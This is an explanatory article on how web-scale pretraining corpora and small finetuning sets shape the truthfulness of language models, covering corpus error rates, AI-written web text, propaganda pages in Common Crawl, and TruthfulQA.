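# Truth and accuracy in web-scale pretraining corpora and small finetuning datasets

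## What are pretraining corpora and finetuning sets, and what would make an output true?

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. In pretraining, the model learns from a pretraining corpus of trillions of tokens, mostly from the web, that nobody has checked for accuracy. The result is a base model, which continues a text in whatever way the corpus makes likely. In finetuning, developers train the base model further on a finetuning set, a far smaller collection of examples that people or other models wrote for the purpose. These examples are typically requests paired with suitable answers. Both datasets affect whether the finished model's outputs are true, but they do so differently, partly because of their size and partly because the model learns different things from each.

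### The training objective

Pretraining repeats one step an enormous number of times. The program reads a stretch of text from the corpus and assigns a probability to each token that could follow. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights (its millions or billions of internal numbers) so that the token that actually followed would have had a higher probability. The quantity this lowers is the loss, the average negative log-probability of the actual next token:

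$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th token of the text, $n$ is the number of tokens and $p$ is the model's probability. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes from a lecture at MIT, gives the same definition for whole documents, but without dividing by length.

A token adds about 0.1 to the sum if the model gave it probability 0.9, and 6.9 if the model gave it probability 0.001. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on small random samples of web text. A model that spread its probability evenly over the vocabulary they used would score about 10.8. Their best run on unfiltered text scored 3.37, which corresponds to a typical (geometric mean) probability of 3.4 per cent for the right token.

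The formula has no term for truth. The term $x_i$ stands for whatever the writer of the document put next. If a page reads "The capital of France is Paris", the update makes "Paris" more probable after "The capital of France is", and it does the same for "Copenhagen" if another page has that instead. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model trained on enough copies of the Copenhagen sentence would learn the wrong capital. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) states that pretraining statements carry no "true/false" labels and give the model only positive examples of fluent language.

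The objective instead favours matching how often each claim appears. Suppose that a share $q$ of documents continue some phrase with claim A and the rest with claim B, and nothing else in the text distinguishes the two groups. If the model gives A the probability $r$, its expected loss is $-q\log r-(1-q)\log(1-r)$, which is smallest when $r=q$. A claim that 30 per cent of those documents make should therefore get a probability of 0.3, whether or not it is true.

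A model learns facts as a by-product of learning to predict text. Much of what people write is accurate, so a model that has stored the capital of France predicts travel guides and school essays better than one that has not. The model's accuracy therefore depends on how accurate the text is.

### What each stage supplies

Finetuning on example answers uses the same loss but counts it only on the answer's tokens. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) did this in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, after joining each request and its answer into a single text. This loss trains the model to reproduce the answers in the set, whether they are right or wrong.

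Many researchers hold the superficial alignment hypothesis, which says that a model's knowledge and abilities come "almost entirely" from pretraining, while later training teaches it which style of output to use. Critics reply that performance on many tasks keeps rising through a great deal of finetuning, which would be odd if the model had already learned everything in pretraining. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) tried to make the claim precise by measuring the length of the shortest program they could find that brings a given model to a given score. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance. Reaching a base model's best performance typically took megabytes to gigabytes, but reaching the same performance after finetuning and the other late stages took far less. This evidence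 suggests that late training mainly makes existing abilities easy to reach. However, the main tasks were school mathematics, translation and following instructions, so the result bears only indirectly on stored facts.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested whether finetuning changes where a model stores facts. They gave a model a true statement ("The city of Paris is in France") and a matching false one ("The city of Seattle is in France"). They then copied the model's internal state at one layer and token from the true run into the false one, and measured how far this moved the answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Repeating this for every layer and token maps where the model stores the fact. For one eight-billion-parameter model, the maps before and after finetuning correlated at 0.979 or better on all seven sets of statements. States from the base model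 still worked when copied into the finetuned one, but copying in the other direction often failed, which suggests that finetuning had added new representations.

The division of labour between pretraining and finetuning is real but not strict. Wang and colleagues finetuned one base model separately on a dozen sets and tested each resulting model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The base model scored 42.3. It scored 50.6 after finetuning on a set called Flan V2, and 30.4 after finetuning on Self-instruct, whose 82,439 examples came from an older language model. Familiarity with the multiple-choice format also affects scores, so part of either change may have little to do with knowledge.

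Dividing training into two stages is a simplification. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model whose every training stage is public. The model was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question answering, and then on 50 or 100 billion more to extend the length of text it can handle. It was then finetuned on example answers, trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that pass a check. The developers deliberately included instruction data in the 100-billion-token stage, so the boundary between corpus and finetuning set is unclear. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a different process, in which the Chinese developer DeepSeek finetunes separate specialist models and then trains a single model to imitate them all.

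### The difference in scale

Most public corpora start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that a small nonprofit has been collecting since 2008. Its August 2026 crawl holds 2.14 billion pages (Common Crawl, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024) reports that Common Crawl supplied more than 80 per cent of the tokens for GPT-3, the model behind the first ChatGPT. Common Crawl's staff stress that the archive is neither the entire web nor a representative sample of it, and they leave the cleaning to whoever uses it.

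In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) gathered everything in the archive from before 2023 into the DCLM pool, which holds 200 billion documents, or 240 trillion tokens. They then removed duplicates and applied quality filters, none of which checks whether a statement is true. This left about 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6 per cent of the pool. Current models train on more; *DeepSeek-V4* reports training its two versions on 32 and 33 trillion tokens.

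Dolly, a well-known finetuning set, is at the other end of the scale. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes it as the work of thousands of employees of the software company Databricks, who wrote summaries, classifications, brainstorming lists and answers to several thousand questions. Wang and colleagues count 15,011 examples, in which the average request has a length of 118.1 and the average answer 91.3. If those lengths are in tokens, an example has about 209 tokens and the whole set about 3.1 million. On that assumption, the filtered DCLM corpus is 1.2 million times as large as Dolly, and the raw pool is 76 million times as large.

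The ratio depends a good deal on the assumed length of each example. *LIMIT* (2023) reports a total of 750,000 tokens for the 1,000 long answers in another set, LIMA. At that average of 750 tokens, 15,000 examples would total about 11 million tokens. Finetuning sets have also grown, as the figures in *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) show.

| Finetuning set | Tokens | Size of the filtered DCLM corpus relative to it |
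|---|---|---|
| Dolly, 15,011 examples of 209 tokens | 3.1 million | 1,200,000 times |
| 15,000 examples of LIMA's average length | 11 million | 340,000 times |
| *Olmo Hybrid*, instruction version, 2.15 million examples | 3.4 billion | 1,100 times |
| *Olmo Hybrid*, reasoning version, 2.93 million examples | 47.6 billion | 80 times |

At 250 words a minute and three-quarters of a word per token, one person could read all of Dolly in about four working weeks, but the filtered corpus would take over 21,000 years of nonstop reading. People can therefore check a small set line by line but can only sample a corpus. However, one wrong answer in Dolly makes up the same share of that set as about 250 million tokens do of the filtered corpus. A text's influence also depends on when it appears in training and how strongly each update changes the weights, but the difference in share is large enough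 that the two kinds of data need different precautions.

### Four standards of correctness

People can call an output correct for at least four different reasons, which writers on the subject easily confuse. NATO's membership illustrates the differences. The alliance had 26 members from 2004, 28 from 2009, 29 from 2017 and 30 from 2020. Finland became the 31st in April 2023 and Sweden the 32nd in March 2024. Suppose someone asks a model trained only on the DCLM pool, which stops before 2023, how many members NATO had at the end of 2024.

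The answer that is true of the world is 32. If "support" means that some document states the claim, the corpus supports several other answers. It will have pages that say 30, 29, 28 and 26, each accurate when it was written. No page could report 32 as the current figure. But pages from 2022 discussed the Finnish and Swedish applications, so a model might still combine this information and output 32, which would be true even though no document states it.

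Another standard is agreement among most sources. It may well favour 28, which was the current figure for eight years, whereas 30 had been current for less than three when the pool ended. This is a guess, and confirming it would require counting the pages. The last standard is the reference answer, the one on a test's answer key. A test from 2018 would have 29 on its key, so the true answer would be scored as wrong.

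Researchers mostly measure agreement with a reference answer, because a computer can check it easily, and report the result as truthfulness. This is often harmless, but not when the reference answer is outdated or wrong. Even with a perfect answer key, researchers must decide how to score a model that declines to answer. OpenAI compared two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong, and gave no specific answer to the other 52 per cent. The older model had a slightly higher share of right answers but gave nearly three times as many wrong ones.

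Hallucination usually means a plausible but false output, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the word this way. The paper notes that others use it for an output with no basis in the training data, and that its mathematical result covers both senses because it assumes training data without errors. Real corpora contain errors, so an output can be false and still have a basis in the training data. For example, "NATO has 28 members" appears on many web pages but is no longer true.

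### Three routes to a false output

A model can output a falsehood because its training text contained it. This is called an imitative falsehood, and the training objective rewards the model for producing it. Imitative falsehoods include popular misconceptions and claims that were true when written but are now outdated, like the old NATO figures.

A model can also fill a gap with a guess. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. A model can make such errors even if no page gives a wrong birthday for Kalai, because it has learned that a date belongs in that position but has too little information to choose the right one. The same paper proves that errors of this sort would occur even if the corpus contained no mistakes.

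A model can also lose knowledge when later training disturbs what earlier training stored or makes it harder to retrieve. The drop from 42.3 to 30.4 after Self-instruct may be an example. This can happen even when neither the corpus nor the finetuning set contains an error.

Imitative falsehoods, guesses and lost knowledge all produce fluent false sentences, but the checks for them differ. The check for an imitative falsehood is to search the corpus for the claim. Guesses tend to change when the question is repeated, as the birthdays did, although a model can also give the same wrong guess each time. Lost knowledge can be detected only by comparing the same model before and after finetuning. The remedies differ too, since deleting false pages does not help a model answer correctly about a birthday that was never in the corpus.

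All three errors come from training and are stored in the model's weights. Many chatbots also search the web during a conversation, which can introduce other errors. The software fetches a page and places its text before the question, and the model predicts its answer from both. If the page is wrong, the answer may well be wrong too, and it will look just like an imitative falsehood. But because the weights have not changed, the error disappears once somebody corrects the page or the software picks a better one, whereas a falsehood from training stays until developers train the model again. Any test of what a model learned in training must therefore run with search switched off. Kalai and colleagues accounted for this when they asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation. None of the three searched the web, so the three different wrong titles they gave could not have come from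 a bad search result.

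## How much of a web corpus is false?

There seems to be no credible overall estimate of the share of claims in a web corpus that are false. Such an estimate would show how much of a model's pretraining text could lead to imitative falsehoods. Researchers have instead measured narrower things, such as contradictions within Wikipedia, junk in one language's corpus, pages from known propaganda sites, and machine-generated text.

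### Why an overall figure is hard to obtain

Many documents in a web corpus contain both true and false claims. If a biography gets forty facts right and the birth year wrong, labelling the whole document true or false either hides the error or exaggerates the problem. The sensible unit to count is therefore the claim, but someone must then decide which sentences make claims. A page may repeat a false rumour in order to refute it, novels are full of statements that nobody meant as fact, and satirical news sites print falsehoods on purpose. Outdated claims, like the old NATO figures, were once right. Competent checkers may also disagree on contested questions, such as whether a minimum wage reduces employment.

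Much of the web can't be checked because there is no reference to check it against. For example, hardly anyone could now establish whether a particular café closed on Mondays in 2014. The measured error rate depends on whether such claims are counted. If 50 of 1,000 claims are false, 650 are true and 300 are uncheckable, the error rate is 5 per cent of all claims but 7.1 per cent of the checkable ones.

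Published fact-checks don't show how much of the web is false, because fact-checkers spend their limited time on claims that look dangerous. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) draws on 236,954 records in ClaimReview, a format many fact-checking organisations use to tag their articles. Fact-checkers rated more than 75 per cent of the claims false or misleading, but this percentage mainly reflects which claims they chose to check.

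### What a random sample would show

Auditors could avoid this bias by choosing claims at random. Suppose that the filtered DCLM corpus, with its 3.8 trillion tokens, holds one checkable claim per 40 tokens. That density is an assumption, and it implies 95 billion claims. If a team checks 1,000 of them at random and finds 50 false, its estimate is 5 per cent, with a 95 per cent margin of error of

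$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.05\times 0.95}{1000}}\approx 0.0135,$$

or about 1.4 percentage points. The true rate probably lies between 3.6 and 6.4 per cent. The size of the corpus hardly affects this margin, so 1,000 claims would serve equally well for a corpus ten times as large.

The same sample is almost useless for cleaning the corpus. At a 5 per cent error rate, the corpus would contain 4.75 billion false claims, and the team would have identified 50 of them, or one in 95 million. The team would also learn little about any particular subject. If one claim in 1,000 concerns vaccines, the sample will contain about one such claim.

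Human readers could not check every claim in a web corpus. For *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) paid annotators to check claims from web pages. Each annotator took 41 minutes on average to check up to five claims from each of five websites, or at least 1.65 minutes per claim. At that pace, one person could check 1,000 claims in about 28 hours, but 95 billion claims would take about 1.3 million working years.

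Checkers also make mistakes, and a larger sample does not remove them. Let $p$ be the true error rate, $s$ the share of false claims that checkers catch, and $f$ the share of true claims that they wrongly mark as false. The rate they report will then be, on average,

$$ps+(1-p)f.$$

With $p=0.05$, $s=0.8$ and $f=0.03$, this comes to 6.85 per cent instead of 5. Checking a million claims would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the error. The team can correct for it by first measuring $s$ and $f$ on claims whose truth it already knows, but that again requires a trustworthy reference.

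Of the researchers covered here, Dolezal and colleagues came closest to doing such a check. They sampled English-language websites that the Internet Archive had first saved between August 2022 and May 2025, and used GPT-4o-mini to pick out up to five verifiable claims per site. Fifty annotators then searched for evidence and marked each claim as supported, refuted, or having conflicting or insufficient evidence. The researchers were testing whether errors rise with the amount of AI-written text, so their main result is a correlation across months, not an overall error rate. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.19) and not statistically significant.

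This is weak evidence that AI text has left the web's accuracy unchanged. The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* points out that fifty annotators checked five sites each, which covers only about 250 sites. Over 33 months, that averages seven or eight sites and at most 38 claims a month. If the true error rate were 5 per cent, chance could easily move a month's figure by 7 points, enough to hide a substantial trend. The method also leaves out vague, unverifiable statements, and Jonas Dolezal, one of the researchers, has acknowledged that AI might be adding more of those.

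### Contradictions within Wikipedia

Auditors can partly avoid the need for an outside reference by looking for statements in a corpus that contradict each other. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, did this for the November 2024 English Wikipedia. They drew 700 facts at random and had a language model search the rest of the encyclopedia for evidence against each one. The model flagged 44, and people confirmed 23 of these as real contradictions, or 3.3 per cent of the sample (99 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 5.0 per cent). The researchers call this a lower bound because their system may have missed some contradictions.

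However, the 3.3 per cent figure is a lower bound on contradictions, not on errors. In one example, a nobleman received the title of Duke of Châtellerault in 1515, but a table elsewhere on Wikipedia dates the title's creation 23 years too early. Both statements count as contradicted, although only the table is wrong. An error that nothing else on Wikipedia contradicts is not counted. The true error rate could therefore be lower or higher than 3.3 per cent.

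Most of the contradictions were small. In the team's larger collection, built from Wikipedia's more important articles, 54.7 per cent were disagreements over numbers, and in 42 per cent of those the numbers differed by one, often in a year. An error of one year matters little to most readers, but it makes an answer wrong on a test that asks for the year.

The contradictions also affect the references that researchers use to check other text. FEVEROUS is a set of claims, paired with evidence from Wikipedia, for testing fact-checking software. Semnani and colleagues found that other Wikipedia content contradicted 7.3 per cent of the claims labelled as supported. A checker could reach opposite verdicts on the same claim depending on which article it retrieved first.

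None of this gives an error rate for the web. Volunteers continually edit Wikipedia and ask for sources, while most websites have no such review. A typical web page may well be less accurate, but the Wikipedia audit does not show by how much.

### Text that machines wrote

Researchers know much more about how much of the web was written by AI than about how much of it is false, because software can check millions of pages for AI writing. Their estimates of the AI-written share still range from a tenth to about a half, largely because they counted different things.

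In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a study for the Pew Research Center, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran the detector Open Pangram on English-language pages from Common Crawl. Of 10,000 pages collected in July 2026, 10 per cent showed significant signs of AI authorship. Many of these pages were older than ChatGPT, and the share was over a third among those published after its release. Dolezal and colleagues looked only at newly published sites and classified about 35 per cent as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. According to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), the marketing firm Graphite found that AI-written and human-written articles had been roughly equal in number since November 2024.

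Raw counts of flagged pages have the same weakness as the fact-checkers' verdicts above, since detectors miss some AI text and wrongly flag some human text. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, corrected for both errors in a study of 5.1 million Common Crawl pages in many languages, from 2019 to 2026. They used texts of known origin to measure how often their two detectors missed AI writing, and pages from before 2022, when almost no AI writing existed, to measure how often the detectors wrongly flagged human writing. They estimated that 24 per cent of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025.

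| Study | Pages counted | Date | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages published since ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | over a third |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age and language, corrected for detector errors | August 2026 | 24% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published English websites | first half of 2025 | about 35% |
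| Graphite, in Axios | Newly published articles | November 2024 to late 2025 | about half |

The difference between 10 and 24 per cent is puzzling, since both teams used Common Crawl and Open Pangram and counted pages of any age. Language cannot explain it, because Visokay and colleagues found more AI text on English pages than on others. Part of the difference probably comes from the correction for missed AI text, and part may come from how much AI editing each team required before counting a page.

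Both teams found that AI text is unevenly spread. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship on only about 1 per cent of .edu and .gov pages in 2026. Visokay and colleagues ranked websites by how many well-connected sites link to them, and found AI text on 11.6 per cent of pages in the top group and 27.5 per cent in the bottom group, which includes small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) reports AI text on Wikipedia too. Detectors set to flag 1 per cent of older articles by mistake flagged over 5 per cent of newly created English ones.

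AI-written text can be true, such as when a careful person uses a chatbot to tidy up an accurate page, so none of these percentages can be used as an error rate. But AI-written pages make claims harder to check, because ten pages that seem to confirm a claim independently may all have come from the same model.

Developers' filters also do not reliably remove machine-written junk. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) examined the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a public corpus filtered from Common Crawl that covers more than a thousand languages. They gave a language model tools for searching and counting the 26.5 million Slovak documents and asked it to find systematic defects. The largest defect it found was a content farm, a network of sites that publish text in bulk to attract visitors. The farm's 1,408,437 machine-generated documents made up 5.3 per cent of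 the total and, because they were longer than average, 12.3 per cent of the words. In one crawl from early 2023, 38.7 per cent of the Slovak documents came from the farm.

The farm's pages passed the filters because their text was recognisably Slovak and no page was a near copy of another. Even stricter thresholds would have kept 86.6 per cent of the farm's documents, but only 52 per cent of the rest. A native speaker who did not know where the documents came from judged 14 of 19 from the farm to be junk or in the wrong language, compared with 2 of 25 from the corpus at large. The speaker did not check whether the documents' claims were true.

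This defect was easy to find once somebody looked. The farm made up 5.3 per cent of the corpus, so a random sample of 300 documents would include about 16 of its pages. Because the pages shared two web-hosting domains, a simple rule could then pick out all 1.4 million. Scattered false claims, such as a wrong birth year in a biography, are harder to find because they have no such marker.

### Pages from known propaganda sites

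Another kind of audit searches the corpus for websites with a record of publishing falsehoods. For *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), researchers at the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council think tank, searched Common Crawl for pages from known Russian and Chinese propaganda operations. They then gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, the opening of an article and let it continue, to test whether it had memorised any of the text. They chose a base model because a chatbot's later training can hide what it learned from its corpus.

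The fastest growth was in pages from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has used AI tools to publish millions of items. In November 2024 the whole Common Crawl archive held 37 articles from the network's English-language site, and a year later it held about 40,000. The site's operators make its pages easy to collect by giving crawlers a directory of them. Even if all 40,000 were in a single monthly crawl of two billion pages, they would make up one page in 50,000.

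DFRLab expects these pages to skew the answers of future models, but it could not test this on Llama, whose training data ends in December 2023, before most of the Pravda pages existed. The effect would depend on how many false documents are needed to change an answer. That number may be small for subjects with little other coverage.

The researchers could run the memorisation test on older material, with mixed results. In January 2023 the Russian state broadcaster RT published an article promoting a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl archived it at least 17 times that year. Llama reproduced the article almost word for word when given the beginning. It did not do this for Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to the Russian influence campaign Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages in 2023.

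DFRLab concludes from this contrast that being in Common Crawl does not guarantee that a page is in a model's training data. Meta filters and deduplicates what it collects, so it may have removed the pages. The model may also have been trained on the pages without memorising them, since models tend to memorise text that is repeated in their training data. RT's article was archived many times, whereas the 10,000 pages may have included many that Common Crawl saved only once. The test is therefore better at showing that a text was in the training data than that it was not. Even a successful result does not show that the model would repeat the claim when asked a question.

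Glassbridge, the Chinese operation that DFRLab examined, was largely absent because its sites load their articles with JavaScript, a programming language that runs in the reader's browser. Common Crawl's software does not run JavaScript, so it saved the pages without the article text. The network also carried press releases as ordinary text, and Llama reproduced almost exactly one that advertised a Chinese state broadcaster's documentary about the Iraq War.

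Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, searched Common Crawl for 326 Chinese government and state media websites and found content from 325 of them. This shows only that the sites are present, because the paper does not report how many pages each one contributed, and much of what a government website publishes is accurate.

Their main concern was what censored text omits. They asked chatbots the same questions in the simplified characters used in mainland China and in the traditional characters used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. When asked about the Uyghurs in simplified characters, ChatGPT described their language, festivals and food and mentioned "some tense relations" with Han Chinese. In traditional characters, it described camps, surveillance and genocide. Every sentence of the first answer might pass a fact-check, so an audit that counts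 false claims would miss this kind of distortion, however large its sample.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders can run these audits only on text they can obtain. Ahmed and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have not published the training data of the models in the study, and have said only that they used publicly available data. Common Crawl is a rough substitute, but as the Reliable Russian News case shows, its archive may differ from what a developer trained on.

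Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The duty began on 2 August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duty began. According to *Just in time*, a note on the rules by the law firm Slaughter and May, fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

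In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) report that an exhaustive search had found only five public summaries of training content by 12 January 2026. None came from a major developer, although several major developers had released updated models by then. Blankvoort and colleagues call this shortage the most prominent problem they met, and suggest that the AI Office host all the summaries on one website. The number may have grown since, because their count predates enforcement. In December 2026, the lawyer Andreas Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office had sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

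Even a complete summary would not let an outsider assess the data's accuracy. Developers use the six-page form to state who made the model, what types of data they used, and which sources the data came from, including public and private datasets, web crawls, users and other AI models. A final part covers how they respected copyright holders' objections and removed illegal content. Lawmakers wanted the summary mainly to help people enforce their rights, such as copyright and data protection. The summary does not have to include the training text or an estimate of how much of it is wrong, and the part about illegal content does not cover most false statements because they are legal.

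A list of sources can still help an auditor decide where to look. If a developer names Common Crawl, an outsider knows that Pravda pages may have been available, but not whether the filters removed them. Estimating an error rate requires the text itself. Šuppa and colleagues could audit Slovak FineWeb2 because its developers had released the documents. They could see several of the defects only because each document came with metadata such as its web address and language score. Anyone could draw 1,000 random claims from that corpus and check them in about a week of full-time work, if the annotators' pace of 1.65 minutes per claim held and each claim had a reliable reference.

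## When documents disagree, which claim does a model learn?

A web corpus often contains several answers to the same question. If the documents are otherwise indistinguishable, the training objective favours giving each answer a probability equal to the share of documents that give it. Real documents do differ in other ways, and the most useful distinction researchers have found so far is whether the errors agree with each other. A model tends to learn the right answer when the wrong ones vary, but it usually shows no such tendency when many documents make the same mistake.

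### TruthfulQA and imitative falsehoods

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer with a high likelihood on the model's training distribution. The paper contrasts these falsehoods with errors a model makes because it has learned that distribution poorly. When asked for 1241 × 123, GPT-3 answered 14812 (the correct product is 152,643), and a model that learned its corpus better would make fewer such errors. But GPT-3 also answered that cracking your knuckles a lot may give you arthritis. If many web pages repeat this belief, a model that learns the corpus better should repeat it more often.

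TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, using 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. The researchers tried a first batch on GPT-3 and dropped the questions it consistently got right, which left 437, then wrote another 380 without trying them out. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" passed. The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged helpful answers, was truthful on 58 per cent of questions, compared with 94 per cent for a person with internet access. Only 21 per cent of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87 per cent of the person's.

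Larger models were generally less truthful. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17 per cent less truthful than a model a sixtieth of its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered "You smash a mirror", while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck.

The researchers had selected many of the questions because GPT-3 got them wrong, so the test might have been exploiting a quirk of large models, such as trouble with unusual phrasing. They checked this with questions that had the same syntax but involved no misconception. Larger models did better on those, which supports the explanation that they had learned the misconceptions from their training text.

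The tendency of larger models to do worse on TruthfulQA did not last. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested models of up to 540 billion parameters on ten other tasks where larger models had done worse. Average performance fell with size at first and then rose again. In January 2025, *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* reported that the most capable models now often scored highest on that benchmark. It attributed part of this to later training that targets truthfulness, since base models scored well below chatbots of similar general ability. But scores also seemed to rise with size among base models, which lack this training. One possible reason is that larger models are better at telling which kinds of text are reliable. Another is that newer corpora may contain TruthfulQA's questions and answers, which have been public since 2021.

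The multiple-choice versions of the test also have flaws. In the original one, several wrong options often paraphrased each other, so a test-taker could do well by picking the odd one out. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6 per cent accuracy without using the questions. TruthfulQA's creators then released a version with one true and one false answer per question, but the wording of the answers still hints at which is true. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier on six features of wording, such as length, hedging and the number of negations. Also without the questions, it identified true answers with 68.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. According to the paper's project page, 25 per cent of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6 per cent of the false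 ones.

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that models can often answer questions from popular multiple-choice tests, including TruthfulQA, without seeing the question. Namjoo and colleagues cite its finding that a small language model trained to choose from the answers alone scored 83 per cent on the two-answer version of TruthfulQA. Some of that score probably reflects real knowledge, because a model can judge whether "Coughing can help stop a heart attack" is true without seeing the question.

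These flaws make high multiple-choice scores harder to interpret, but they don't undermine the 2021 result, for which people graded full-sentence answers. Namjoo and colleagues removed the worst pairs and kept 476 of 790. On the remaining pairs, the six features reach only 52.2 per cent, and models rank in nearly the same order as before.

Newer models still have trouble with misconceptions. *Cancer-Myth* is a set of 585 questions written from the perspective of cancer patients, each containing a false assumption. None of the models tested, which included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, corrected the false assumption more than 43 per cent of the time. The models had not necessarily learned the myths. A precautionary prompt raised the figure to 80 per cent, so they could often identify the error when told to look for one. But with that prompt they also reported false assumptions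 in 41 per cent of a separate set of questions that had none.

### Random errors and coherent errors

TruthfulQA can't show how many documents made each claim, or whether a model would favour the truth if the numbers were equal. Krestnikov (2026) studied this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once solved correctly and once wrongly. The main corpus had 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, with step-by-step solutions in English.

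For example, 3(2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15. In the random-error corpus, the wrong solution contained an arbitrary mistake in one step, which might lead to 2x + 11. In the coherent-error corpus, the wrong solutions to all problems of a type followed the same false rule. If the rule is a(b + c) = ab + c, the answer becomes 2x + 5.

Pair accuracy is the percentage of problems on which a model gives the right solution a higher probability than one wrong solution. This measure is misleading when errors can take several forms. Suppose that each problem has four possible wrong solutions, and a model has learned only that half of all solutions are right. It gives the right solution a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.125. Pair accuracy is then 100 per cent, even though the wrong solutions together are as probable as the right one.

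Krestnikov therefore compared the right answer with all the wrong ones together:

$$\text{share}=\frac{c}{c+f_1+f_2+\dots+f_k}$$

Here $c$ is the model's probability for the right answer, and $f_1$ to $f_k$ are its probabilities for all the false strings the error-generating program could have produced for that problem. In the example, the share is 0.5/(0.5 + 4 × 0.125) = 0.5. If the model had memorised the one error in the corpus, it would give that error a probability of 0.5 and the other three 0, and the share would still be 0.5. A share above 0.5 therefore means the model gives the right answer more probability than its frequency in the corpus explains.

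| Model size (parameters) | Pair accuracy, random errors | Share, random errors | Share, coherent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

The 86-million-parameter model assigned 59.0 per cent of the probability to the right answer when errors were random. This is a real preference, but its 9-point lead over chance is only about a quarter of the 37-point lead that pair accuracy suggests. The share was nearly the same, 59.4 per cent, for a second corpus in which the right and wrong solutions belonged to different problems.

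A small model assigns some probability to strings it never saw, and many of these count as possible errors, so the smaller models' low shares do not mean that they favour falsehoods. Krestnikov trained models on a related corpus without any false rule, where the share should be 100 per cent. The smallest model reached only 64.1 per cent, and the largest reached 99.7 per cent.

No model favoured true solutions over false ones when the errors were coherent. The shares for true solutions were slightly under 50 per cent because the false solutions were a little shorter on average, and models tend to give shorter strings more probability. Among solutions of equal length, the shares were between 46.7 and 49.3 per cent.

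The same happened with ordinary prose. Krestnikov took paragraphs from Wikipedia and made false versions by consistently replacing one name with another, so every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". After training on equal amounts of true and false text, models gave the true version of a new paragraph the higher probability only 45.9 to 48.7 per cent of the time.

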